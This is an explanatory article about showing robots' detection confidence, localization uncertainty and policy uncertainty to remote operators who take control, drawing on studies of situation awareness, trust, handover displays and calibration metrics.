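# Displaying robot perception and policy uncertainty to operators taking control

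## What does an operator need to know on taking control of a robot?

Robots and automated vehicles do much of their work without human control, but many still depend on a person who can step in. A handover is the transfer of control from the automated system to that person, whichever of them starts it. The person may be far away. Remote monitoring is common for pavement delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and machines in places too dangerous for people, according to *Attune* (2026), a paper on where robot operators direct their attention. Many of these machines also compute the uncertainty in what their sensors detected, in their own position and in their choice of action. Designers can show these figures on the operator's screen, but whether they help depends on what the operator has to do after taking control.

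In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a wheeled robot with one arm is fetching a box of supplies in a hospital. Halfway down a corridor, it stops beside a linen trolley with its arm half raised. A notification appears in a control room across town, where the operator has been watching other robots. She opens the camera view and sees the trolley, a closed door and the edge of the gripper. She has to get the robot moving again without hitting anyone, but she does not yet know why it stopped.

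Several different faults would produce the same picture. The object detector, the model that finds and names things in the camera image, may have missed the trolley's low shelf or labelled the trolley as a person. The robot's position on its map may be two metres out, so that the map shows open floor where there is a wall. The policy, the program or learned model that turns observations into actions, may have had no training on trolleys parked across corridors and may have picked a poor action. The cause may also be a jammed wheel, a failed motor or a nurse who pressed the emergency stop. One fault can also be mistaken for another. If the map position is wrong, a working policy may steer the robot towards a wall.

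In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) drew up a fault tree for a similar machine, a simulated robot that carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Its branches are navigation, object detection and planning the arm's motion, and they end in specific causes: the object is absent, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. The tree also separates external causes, which a person can see in the scene, from internal ones, which are often hardware or software failures and aren't visible. This distinction matters to the hospital operator because looking harder at the video will reveal a trolley in the way but not a failed software module.

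### Noticing, deciding and fault finding

The operator has three tasks, which studies often treat as one. Noticing trouble means recognizing that something is wrong or soon will be. Deciding to take control means judging that the robot will do better with help than alone. Fault finding means identifying which part of the system or feature of the scene caused the trouble.

A display can serve one of these tasks well and be useless for another. A lamp that turns red whenever the robot's overall confidence drops is enough for noticing trouble, provided it does not turn red too often. It is less good for deciding whether to interrupt, because the operator also has to consider how serious a failure would be. A moderate chance of knocking over a drip stand justifies interrupting, while the same chance of dropping a towel does not. The lamp is close to worthless for fault finding, since it would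 look the same whether the problem was in the detector, the map position or the policy. A full diagnostic log may contain the cause, but nobody would notice trouble by reading it.

Das and colleagues tested fault finding separately from noticing a failure, because the robot in their experiment had already halted. They showed 70 non-experts a series of failures and asked them to name each cause and pick a remedy. Some participants got no explanation, some read only which action had failed (for example, that the robot could not find the object), and some also read the reason (that the object was hidden from view). Some explanations of each kind also included the last action the robot had completed. People improved more at naming the cause when they read the reason than when they read only the failed action. The fuller explanations more or less contained the answer, so this is weak evidence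 that people can work out a diagnosis from hints. It is better evidence that people who know only which step failed still have much of the diagnosis to do. A low confidence score from an object detector does little more than identify a step.

The decision to take control should be measured separately from what the operator does next, since an operator can step in at the right moment and still send the robot to the wrong place. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), remote operators watched a simulated tracked robot explore rough ground. When they thought it needed help, they set waypoints, which are points for it to drive to. The robot's actions had been recorded beforehand, so every participant saw the same run until they stepped in, and the study could compare how close to each planned failure they intervened. The study separately examined whether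 their waypoints helped the robot recover.

### Situation awareness

When the operator opens the camera view, she lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) identifies Mica Endsley's model of it as the most cited and most widely used. The model has three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending them, and projecting what they will do next. In the corridor, the operator perceives the trolley and the raised arm, and comprehends that the arm cannot swing left without striking the trolley. She projects that if she reverses the robot, its base will clear the door frame but its gripper will not.

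Remote work makes each level harder, because the operator sees only what the cameras cover. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) lists what awareness involves when a person navigates and inspects through a robot: judging clearance, keeping track of the route, locating targets, and relating each camera view to the robot's body. The last is easy to overlook, but the hospital operator has to work out whether the grey edge at the bottom of her screen is the robot's gripper or part of the trolley.

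The operator also needs to know the robot's own state, starting with who is in control of it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a requirement that a system notify its operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation, so that the operator can prepare and does not act on a mistaken idea of the machine's state. An operator who thinks the robot is waiting for her when it is about to resume its route is worse off than one who has never seen a confidence score.

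The standard way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers run the task in a simulator, freeze it at moments the participant cannot predict, and blank the displays. The participant then answers quick questions covering all three levels. For the corridor, the participant might have to say how far the trolley is from the robot's left side, whether the gripper is holding anything, and what the robot will hit first if it keeps turning. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's records and count an answer as right if it falls within a set tolerance. They draw the questions at random from a large fixed set, because people who know which questions are coming will study those items and neglect the rest.

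SAGAT measures knowledge directly instead of inferring it from performance, which may be good or bad for other reasons. But the score reflects only what the questions cover. If none of them concerns the robot's map position, a participant can score perfectly and still not know that the map position is wrong. A higher SAGAT score with an uncertainty display is therefore evidence about fault finding only if the questions covered faults.

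### Time budget and takeover request

How much of this an operator can do depends on how much time they have. A takeover request is the system's signal that a person must take control. The time budget is the time between that signal and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. In the driving simulator of Kunze and colleagues, the request came as a visual cue and a sound, with seven seconds left before a collision. Drivers had been doing a visual search task on a tablet. A person who has seven seconds to look up, take in the road and act has little time to work out which sensor failed.

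Remote operators usually take over in calmer conditions. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts in remote operation to lay out the steps of a handover from an automated vehicle. In the resulting sequence, the vehicle detects a problem and notifies the operator while it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which will probably end at a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state. She then chooses how much control to take. In remote driving she steers the vehicle herself, while in remote assistance she gives higher-level commands, such as waypoints, that the automation carries out. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, handovers from a vehicle still in motion remain unexplored.

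The robot beside the trolley has stopped, so its operator may have minutes to compare the map with the video, check the arm and look for a cause before she moves anything. If a patient on a stretcher needs to get past, or the robot is still rolling towards a staircase when the notification arrives, she has only seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, and fault finding must wait until the robot is safe. A display that works well for a stationary robot may be far too slow to use in these cases.

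### Appropriate trust

An operator brings to each handover an opinion of the robot, which affects how closely she watches it and how readily she steps in. The usual account of this comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. For example, an operator who trusts the automation may still have no time to engage it.

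Operators can trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. The aim is appropriate trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do. Lee and See describe how well trust matches capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

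Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Engineers also speak of model calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it succeeds. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. The hospital operator's trust has poor resolution if she trusts the robot almost equally in an empty corridor and a crowded ward, although it copes far worse in the ward.

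Specificity is the degree to which an operator's trust applies to a particular part of the robot or a particular moment. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when the corridor lights fail and recovers when they come back on. With high functional specificity, she may trust the robot's map position but doubt its object detector. An operator's trust can be very well calibrated without being specific. She may know, correctly, that the robot completes nine trips in ten, but not know where to look for the problem when a trip fails.

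Functional specificity therefore matters most for fault finding, and a single overall confidence score cannot provide it, however accurate. Lee and See point out that developing it may require specific information about the automation at each level of detail, which is a good reason to show separate scores for different parts of the robot.

### The case for and against showing uncertainty

Three kinds of score are the obvious candidates to show an operator taking control. Detection confidence is the score a perception model assigns to a detection, such as 0.62 for "trolley". Localization uncertainty is the robot's own estimate of how far its computed position may be from its true position. The robot usually cannot observe the actual distance, which is called the localization error. Policy uncertainty is any measure of a policy's uncertainty about which action to take or whether it will succeed.

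An operator who sees that localization uncertainty has climbed over the last twenty metres of the corridor, while the other two scores have stayed steady, will check the map before she touches the arm. If she had seen it as it climbed, she might have stepped in before the robot stopped. Experimental evidence supports this earlier warning, at least for drivers. Kunze and colleagues found that a continuous display of the car's uncertainty helped people gain situation awareness before a critical moment and take over more safely.

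The same experiment also provides the main argument against such a display, which significantly raised drivers' workload and interfered with their other task. Reading each extra figure takes time away from looking at the scene. *Attune* notes from earlier research that poorly designed operator interfaces lead to high workload, poor memory and misdirected attention. Three fluctuating numbers beside a video feed could easily have these effects.

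People who do this work are lukewarm about confidence scores. The nine experts interviewed for Wolf and Diermeyer rated 57 possible display items at each stage of a handover, from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (nice to have) to 2 (necessary). Some of their average ratings were:

| Display item | Remote assistance, during handover to the operator | Remote driving, during handover to the operator | Remote driving, once the operator is driving |
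|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Obstacle highlighting | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Explanation of the AI's behaviour | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| AI confidence score | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

Only four experts rated remote assistance and five rated remote driving, and their ratings are opinions about permanent displays, not backed by performance measurements. Still, it makes sense that those who would have to drive wanted the score at handover, had little use for it afterwards, and rated an explanation somewhat higher. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It ranks the forms that a robot's assessment of its own ability can take, from an estimate of the probability of success (the least sophisticated) to an explanation of the causes behind the assessment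 (the most sophisticated). Operators need that explanation to find a fault, and the three scores don't provide it.

The most serious objection is probably that confidence figures can reassure an operator when they shouldn't. A detector scores only the objects it reports, so if it misses a trolley shelf, the screen shows no score for the shelf and high confidence for everything else. A policy can also be confident and wrong. If a wheel jams, all three figures may still look normal, and an operator who assumes they cover the whole robot will spend her time plotting a new route that it cannot drive.

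## How does a robot compute detection confidence, localization uncertainty and policy uncertainty?

A robot separately computes detection confidence from a camera image or laser scan, localization uncertainty from its movements and sensor readings over time, and policy uncertainty from the model that picks its next action.

### Detection confidence

According to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), most object detectors turn an image into a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a score for every class, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Many candidates are duplicates or noise. The software deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression, and drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the operator sees only the remaining boxes.

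For each class, the network outputs a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into class scores by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For the box around the linen trolley, the logits might be 2.0 for trolley, 1.1 for bed and 0.4 for person. The exponentials are 7.39, 3.00 and 1.49, so the scores are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The scores always add up to one, even when the object belongs to none of the classes, so a portable X-ray machine in the corridor may get a fairly high score as a trolley. Lowering all three logits by the same amount would leave the scores unchanged.

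*SAM 3* (2025), by Carion, Gustafson and colleagues at Meta, finds every object in an image that matches a short phrase typed by the user. The model computes one score for each candidate object and another for whether the phrase applies to anything in the image, then multiplies them. If the phrase is "trolley", a displayed 0.63 might mean a good candidate (0.9) in an image that may not contain a trolley (0.7), or a doubtful candidate (0.7) in an image that very probably does (0.9). Some language models that can draw boxes produce no confidence by default. In *DetPO* (2026), the baseline model gave no scores for its boxes, so the researchers assigned each box 1.0, a placeholder that an operator would mistake for certainty if it were displayed.

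Scores from different detectors are not on the same scale, and a high score may refer to the wrong object. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, Yuanzhi He (2026) placed a target such as a milk carton on a simulated table and put three to twelve other food items in front of it. The target was visible from the fixed camera in every scene with three items, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. The average confidence of one detector, Grounding DINO, stayed at about 0.40 throughout because it drew its boxes around similar items nearby. The score of another, OWLv2, fell from 0.12 to 0.04, but an operator used to Grounding DINO would read both OWLv2 scores as failures. A confidence of 0.40 next to "milk carton" is at best evidence that a milk carton is somewhere in view, which may not be the one the operator wants.

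A detector can also label an object confidently but place its box badly. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a paper on detecting pedestrians in crowds, gives the example of a person with only their head in view. The network confidently labels the person but has little evidence for where the bottom of the box should be. Some detectors therefore predict a range of possible positions for each edge, with a probability for each position. If the probability is spread over forty pixels rather than concentrated on one position, the edge could be anywhere in that range. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) summarizes the spread by averaging the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, over the four edges.

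In detection papers, "localization uncertainty" often means uncertainty about where a box lies in an image, not where the robot is on its map. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) reports it alongside the class score, while *DensePed-Lite* subtracts it from the score. The designer of an operator's display needs to know which method the robot's detector uses, because a low score after subtraction may mean an uncertain label, an uncertain box or both.

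Even a tight bounding box gives only an object's direction. To place the object on a map, the robot also needs the object's distance and its own position. In *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), a robot detected a yellow box and a red cylinder with the same confidence, 0.51, but its position estimates were off by about 0.3 m for the box and about 2.4 m for the cylinder. The paper attributes the errors to poor distance estimates, a mismatch in the camera's field of view and accumulated error in the robot's position.

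A missed object has no box and therefore no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether the scores of the other objects can indicate that one was missed. They ran a laser-based detector on recorded drives and looked for moments when it had missed a road user in the strip ahead of the car. They treated a scene as more suspicious the lower its highest confidence score was. They measured this signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The signal scored 0.436, slightly worse than chance, probably because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the top score. A separate monitor that used the detector's internal signals over several moments reached 0.704.

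*SAFARI* (2026) describes a robot that searches for litter and inspects tanks. Its detector also gives a confidence for each detection but no estimate of how often it misses an object that is there, so the system treats an empty view as stronger evidence of absence when the camera is close. An operator's display could similarly shade the parts of the corridor that the camera has covered from nearby. The shading would still be a rough guide, because glare, transparency and poor contrast also cause misses.

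### Localization uncertainty

A robot indoors usually has no satellite signal, so it has to estimate its position. A program called a filter does this by repeating two steps many times a second. It first predicts the new position from the motion of the wheels, which adds uncertainty because wheels slip. It then corrects the prediction by comparing laser or camera readings with the map, which removes some of the uncertainty. It outputs an estimated position and a covariance matrix, a small table of the variance in each direction and how much errors in different directions vary together.

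Suppose the hospital robot's position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.30 m along the corridor and 0.10 m across it. This is plausible because the walls fix its sideways position well, while a long blank corridor has few features to show how far along it the robot is. If the two errors are unrelated, the covariance matrix has variances of 0.09 and 0.01 square metres on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software can draw this on the map as an ellipse centred on the estimated position, with its long axis along the corridor. If the errors were correlated, the zeros would be replaced by other numbers and the ellipse would tilt.

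The designer chooses how many standard deviations the ellipse covers. At one standard deviation, its half-axes are 0.30 m and 0.10 m. If the errors follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the error falls within an ellipse of c standard deviations with probability 1 − e^(−c²/2). That is about 39% for one standard deviation and 86% for two. The figure for one standard deviation is lower than the 68% for a one-dimensional Gaussian because both errors have to be small at once. To hold 95%, c has to be about 2.45, which gives half-axes of about 0.73 m and 0.24 m. The same estimate can therefore appear as an ellipse 0.6 m long or almost 1.5 m long, and an operator who doesn't know which one is displayed cannot judge how far off the robot's estimate may be.

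The ellipse also leaves out heading. If the robot's heading estimate is off by 5 degrees, a doorway 10 m ahead will appear almost 0.9 m from where it should be, even when the position estimate is perfect.

The map can show the robot in the wrong place even when the ellipse is small, because the covariance describes how large the errors would be if the filter's assumptions were correct. In the basic form of the widely used Kalman filter, a correction reduces the variance from P to PR/(P + R), where R is the assumed variance of the sensor. If P is 0.09 m² and R is 0.04 m², the new variance is about 0.028 m², a standard deviation of 0.17 m. The sensor's reading shifts the estimated position but isn't in this formula, so the ellipse shrinks by the same amount whether the reading confirms the prediction or contradicts it.

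Suppose the corridor has identical doors every four metres. After a restart, the filter matches the door beside the robot to a door two places further along on the map. Every later laser scan fits the wrong place almost as well as the right one because the doors repeat. The ellipse shrinks with each correction, until the screen shows one a few tens of centimetres long around a point eight metres from the robot. Many filters reject readings that are far from the prediction, but these readings are close to it, so they are not rejected. A particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, can fail in the same way if all its candidates have gathered at the wrong door. The operator would need outside evidence, such as a room number in the video, to discover the error.

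The Gaussian assumption can fail too. In *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu and Campbell (2025) studied cars that find their position by matching camera images to stored ones. They trained a model on drives in sun, snow and darkness to predict the distribution of the position error from the content of each image pair. In poor weather and light, the errors were not Gaussian, and a mixture of Gaussians predicted them better. A mixture can have two separate peaks, which a single ellipse represents badly. If the hospital robot is equally likely to be at either of two doors eight metres apart, the ellipse will be centred halfway between them, where the robot almost certainly isn't.

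### Policy uncertainty

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. There is no standard formula for a VLA's uncertainty, and researchers use several types of estimates that differ mainly in the kind of uncertainty they measure.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how poorly the training data support a situation, and notes that relevant new demonstrations reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or chance that more data would not remove, such as when demonstrators do a task in several valid ways. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) writes the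 total variance of an action as the sum of the two. The aleatoric part is the action's variance under each plausible version of the model, averaged across versions. The epistemic part is the variance of the average action from one version to another.

Suppose the hospital robot's arm can pass an obstacle 0.2 m to the left or right, and engineers have trained many copies of its policy. In a familiar scene where demonstrators went left half the time, every copy also goes left half the time. The variance is 0.04 square metres, all of it within each copy and therefore aleatoric. In an unfamiliar scene, half the copies might always go left and the other half always right. The variance is the same, but all of it is between the copies and therefore epistemic. The operator can probably accept either movement in the familiar scene, but she should look before accepting any in the unfamiliar one.

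The simplest estimate uses the probabilities of action tokens. Some VLAs generate movements the way language models generate words, by choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary. In several of these models, each token stands for one dimension of the movement, such as the height of the hand or the opening of the gripper. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens across dimensions. This average can hide a low probability in one dimension. If six dimensions have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper has 0.20, the average is still 0.84. The model has also learned to predict the next movement, not whether the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel use the average as a proxy for success, reasoning that a policy tends to assign high probabilities in familiar situations, where it is also more likely to succeed. Since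 the estimate comes from one fixed model, it mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

Many newer VLAs generate movements with flow matching, so they have no token probabilities to average. Flow matching starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps, often ten, until they form a short sequence of movements. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so software can generate several sequences from the same camera image and measure their spread. This too mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because the model stays the same.

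*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the single run the robot needs anyway, which avoids the time it takes to generate many samples. It proves that when only one action is possible, the path from random numbers to finished movement is a straight line at constant speed, and it uses the amount the path bends as the estimate. In a VLA called π0.5, the paths were almost straight as the arm approached a mug. They bent at the moment of grasping, when the model had to determine whether and when to close the gripper, and they curved sharply in situations outside its training, such as unexpected collisions. The sampled movements were also widely scattered in those situations, so their spread does not measure only aleatoric uncertainty. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between bending and spread ranged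 from 0.38 to 0.83.

The two measures may match imperfectly partly because they describe different things. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes the spread of all the actions a policy might produce from the ambiguity along the path to the one it is producing. This ambiguity seems closer to what an operator wants to know about the movement under way. Neither measure helps when the policy is confident and wrong. In one of Rao and colleagues' simulations, a robot that should have turned off a burner turned on a different one. The bending stayed low, and more samples would probably have led to the same burner, because the error arose earlier, in the part of the model that interprets instructions.

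Epistemic uncertainty can be estimated more directly by training several policies and measuring how much they disagree. The policies should agree where the demonstrations determine what to do, and elsewhere each generalizes differently. Training a large vision-language-action (VLA) model from scratch several times takes too much compute, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) fine-tunes two copies of one pre-trained model on the same data in different random orders.

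Römer and colleagues call their measure velocity-field disagreement. It compares two policies that receive the same camera images, instruction and random starting numbers. One policy adjusts the numbers step by step into a movement. At each point along its path, the software computes the velocity that each policy would apply there and squares the difference. It then repeats the process along the other policy's path and averages the results over a small batch of random starts. Each squared difference is weighted by s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the path completed. The weight is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at nine-tenths, so disagreement close to the finished movement matters most. This weight was derived mathematically, and in the ideal case it makes the sum equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence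 over all pairs of policies is an approximate upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty.

Comparing finished movements would be simpler but can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. If two policies each go left half the time, they agree completely, yet movements drawn from them independently will land on opposite sides half the time. Comparing velocities at the same point avoids this problem. Keller and colleagues note that the members of an ensemble (a group of separately trained models) often end up behaving alike, and that their disagreement can follow aleatoric noise more closely than gaps in the data.

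Lee and Har make small random changes to the weights of one trained policy, which avoids training more policies. They give the original and four altered copies the same input and random starting numbers, then calculate the variance of the five predicted movements, averaged over all time steps and dimensions. The uncertainty score is the mean of this value over the five most recent predictions, which smooths out brief jumps. The robot carries out only the original policy's movement. Small changes to the weights should hardly affect an action that the training data firmly determine, so a large change in the action is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

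Keller and colleagues measure the distance from the training data instead of comparing actions. A VLA converts each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar situations should have embeddings that are close together. The method compares the current embedding with those of the training demonstrations and computes a score between 0 and 1 that rises with distance. With a single demonstration and one of their settings, the score would be about 0.001 at the demonstration, 0.75 at the distance where the similarity has dropped to one half, and almost 1 far away. The score reflects epistemic uncertainty, but it measures unfamiliarity, so it may be high even when the robot can cope, for example with an unfamiliar floor colour. Running the same calculation on one camera's images or on the instruction alone gives a separate score for each input.

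The costs of these methods vary widely:

| Estimate | Mainly measures | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of action tokens | Aleatoric | Almost none |
| Spread among sampled actions | Aleatoric | One run of the action generator per extra sample; Rao and colleagues allowed 32 samples per decision for the methods they compared |
| Bending of the path | Aleatoric, but also rises in unfamiliar situations | Almost none |
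| Disagreement among policies | Epistemic | Training each further policy, plus 89 ms per prediction with two policies or 251 ms with four (Römer and colleagues) |
| Change when weights are altered | Epistemic | No training; four extra runs per prediction (Lee and Har), or 29 ms in a reduced version (Römer and colleagues) |
| Distance from training data | Epistemic | One pass through the training observations, then 0.8 GPU-minutes for 500 situations, against 38.8 for velocity-field disagreement (Keller and colleagues) |

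The timings come from different hardware and set-ups, so the milliseconds and GPU-minutes are not comparable. An operator would hardly notice an extra 251 ms before a number appears on her screen, but the delay matters more for the robot because the calculation made each prediction take about two and a half times as long. Römer and colleagues reduced the delay for two policies to 32 ms by comparing the policies at one point on one path, which slightly reduced accuracy.

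### Why the three do not fit on one gauge

The hospital operator's screen might show 0.62 for the trolley, 0.30 m for the map position and 0.004 for the policy. These numbers are hard to combine into one gauge because they differ in their units and in whether higher is better. Detection confidence has no unit, and higher is better. Localization uncertainty is in metres, with a separate figure in degrees for heading, and lower is better. Policy uncertainty can be a probability, a variance or a distance from training data. Lee and Har's score averages the variances of positions, rotations and the gripper, so it has no single physical unit. Its size also depends on how strongly the engineers alter the weights, which Lee and Har set to 0.6 in their main simulations and 0.1 on a real arm.

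Converting all three measures to a scale from 0 to 100 would remove the units, but someone would still have to decide how many centimetres of position error are as bad as a given drop in detection confidence. The answer depends on where the robot is. An uncertainty of 0.30 m hardly matters in the middle of a wide ward but is far too much at a lift door with 0.10 m to spare on each side. Averaging the scores also hides single faults. A robot with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has the same average as one with three scores of 70, although only the first has a serious problem in one part.

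Entropy seems to be a better common measure, since it can describe uncertainty about both position and label. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026), on a robot that searches for a particular object, computes one entropy for where the candidate objects are and another for which of them is the target. The total is the sum of the two only because the paper assumes that the candidates' locations are independent of the target's identity.

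That assumption does not hold for the hospital robot. The survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes some localization programs that recognize objects as landmarks and give less weight to uncertain ones, so poor detections can make the position less certain. An error in the robot's position also shifts the objects it places on the map, as it did with the red cylinder. If the policy uses the same camera as the detector, a smear on the lens can affect all three figures, so adding them could count the same problem three times.

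A single number would be meaningful only if it estimated something specific, such as how likely the robot is to hit something in the next five metres. To produce it, engineers would need records from many runs of the three figures and what happened next. That number could help the operator decide whether to take control, but she would still need the separate figures to know whether to check the camera, the map or the arm first.

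## How far can the confidence of learned models be believed?

Suppose a robot's policy outputs 90% confidence at the start of each of 100 attempts at a task, and the robot succeeds in 70 of them. The policy's confidence is 20 percentage points too high. If the policy were perfectly calibrated, the robot would succeed in 90% of the attempts that start with 90% confidence, 60% of those that start with 60%, and so on. An operator cannot judge calibration from a single attempt, because even a well-calibrated policy fails in about one in ten of the attempts to which it assigns 90% confidence.

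### Calibration and discrimination

Real policies output many different confidence values, so researchers group episodes with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

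The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across bins, weighted by the number of episodes in each. A bin holding n of the N total episodes contributes (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|. The policy above has one bin and an ECE of 0.20. If it also reported 60% on another 100 episodes and succeeded in 65, the second bin would have a gap of 0.05 and the ECE would be 0.125. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

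The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a policy reports 90% confidence in each of 100 episodes and succeeds in 70, each success contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split this score into two parts. The first is the squared calibration gap, here 0.2² = 0.04. The second, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, reflects how mixed the outcomes are among episodes with the same confidence. Displaying 70% instead of 90% would remove the first part but not the second, because the operator would still see the same number for every episode.

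The second part shrinks only when the score differs between episodes that succeed and episodes that fail. This property is called discrimination and is measured by the AUROC. Suppose another policy's confidence is 95% on each of the 70 successes and 85% on each of the 30 failures. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.29 because its confidence is 5 points too low on the successes and 85 points too high on the failures. An operator could still use it well after learning that a score below 90% signals failure.

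A score can also be well calibrated and useless. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, compared several ways of estimating whether a simulated robot arm would finish its task. One of them gave every episode the same number, the success rate in earlier runs:

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC for failures (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every episode | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
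| Logistic regression on the policy's internal signals | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three. An operator watching twenty such robots would see about 91% on every screen and would not be able to tell which robot to check first.

Making a model's confidence better at separating reliable from unreliable predictions can worsen its calibration. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, a study of how robots might anticipate what people do, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a model five times what a person in a kitchen video would do next, then merged the five ranked lists. The merging method that best separated reliable from unreliable predictions had the worst calibration for the top-ranked action, while a single unmerged answer had the best. Which property matters more depends on the operator's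 task. An operator choosing which robot to check first needs only a good ranking, but one deciding whether a 10% chance of knocking over a drip stand justifies an interruption needs the 10% to be right.

### Object detectors in changed conditions

The current worry about calibration dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues argued that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. They proposed a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out examples. Dividing the hospital robot's logits for trolley, bed and person by 2 would lower the trolley's score from 0.62 to 0.48. The trolley would still have the highest score, so the detector would make the same decision with less confidence.

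Later work was more encouraging about data similar to the training data. According to Zollo and Zemel, Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that more accurate networks were generally better calibrated and easier to recalibrate. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse when the data differ from the training data, and this remains a problem.

A detector can also misplace a box, so some versions of ECE account for the box's position, as *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes. The paper also cites a systematic comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that well-designed corrections applied after training can beat methods that build calibration into training. A hospital that buys a finished detector could therefore benefit from such corrections, provided it can collect labelled images from its own corridors.

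Bad weather and darkness make confidence scores less reliable. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night and stayed above 0.53 in every adverse condition. Even in clear weather, the scores were off by 44 percentage points on average, so they can hardly be treated as probabilities. Small detectors that find and label objects in one step were steadier across conditions than two-stage and transformer-based ones.

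Not all detectors have such large errors. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) tested how well a detector built on an image-generating model carried over to new kinds of images. Its calibration error was 8.5% and 8.7% on two sets of street scenes and 5.5% on clip art, lower than a standard detector's. The two papers used different data and different versions of the measure, so comparing their results reveals little about which design is better. But the results differ enough that an operator can't assume a typical error for detectors in general.

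The operator also can't assume that the model's confidence is always too high. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection in new settings, a detector moved to unfamiliar surroundings may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones. Whether the scores are too high or too low can depend on the object's class, its size or where it appears in the image. In a dim corridor, the hospital robot might be overconfident about trolleys and underconfident about people, and no single correction to the display would fix both.

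Engineers can correct a model's overconfidence in new conditions fairly easily if they have labelled examples from those conditions, but they usually don't. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows that methods using only the original data overestimate how accurate the model will be in the new setting, and so leave it overconfident.

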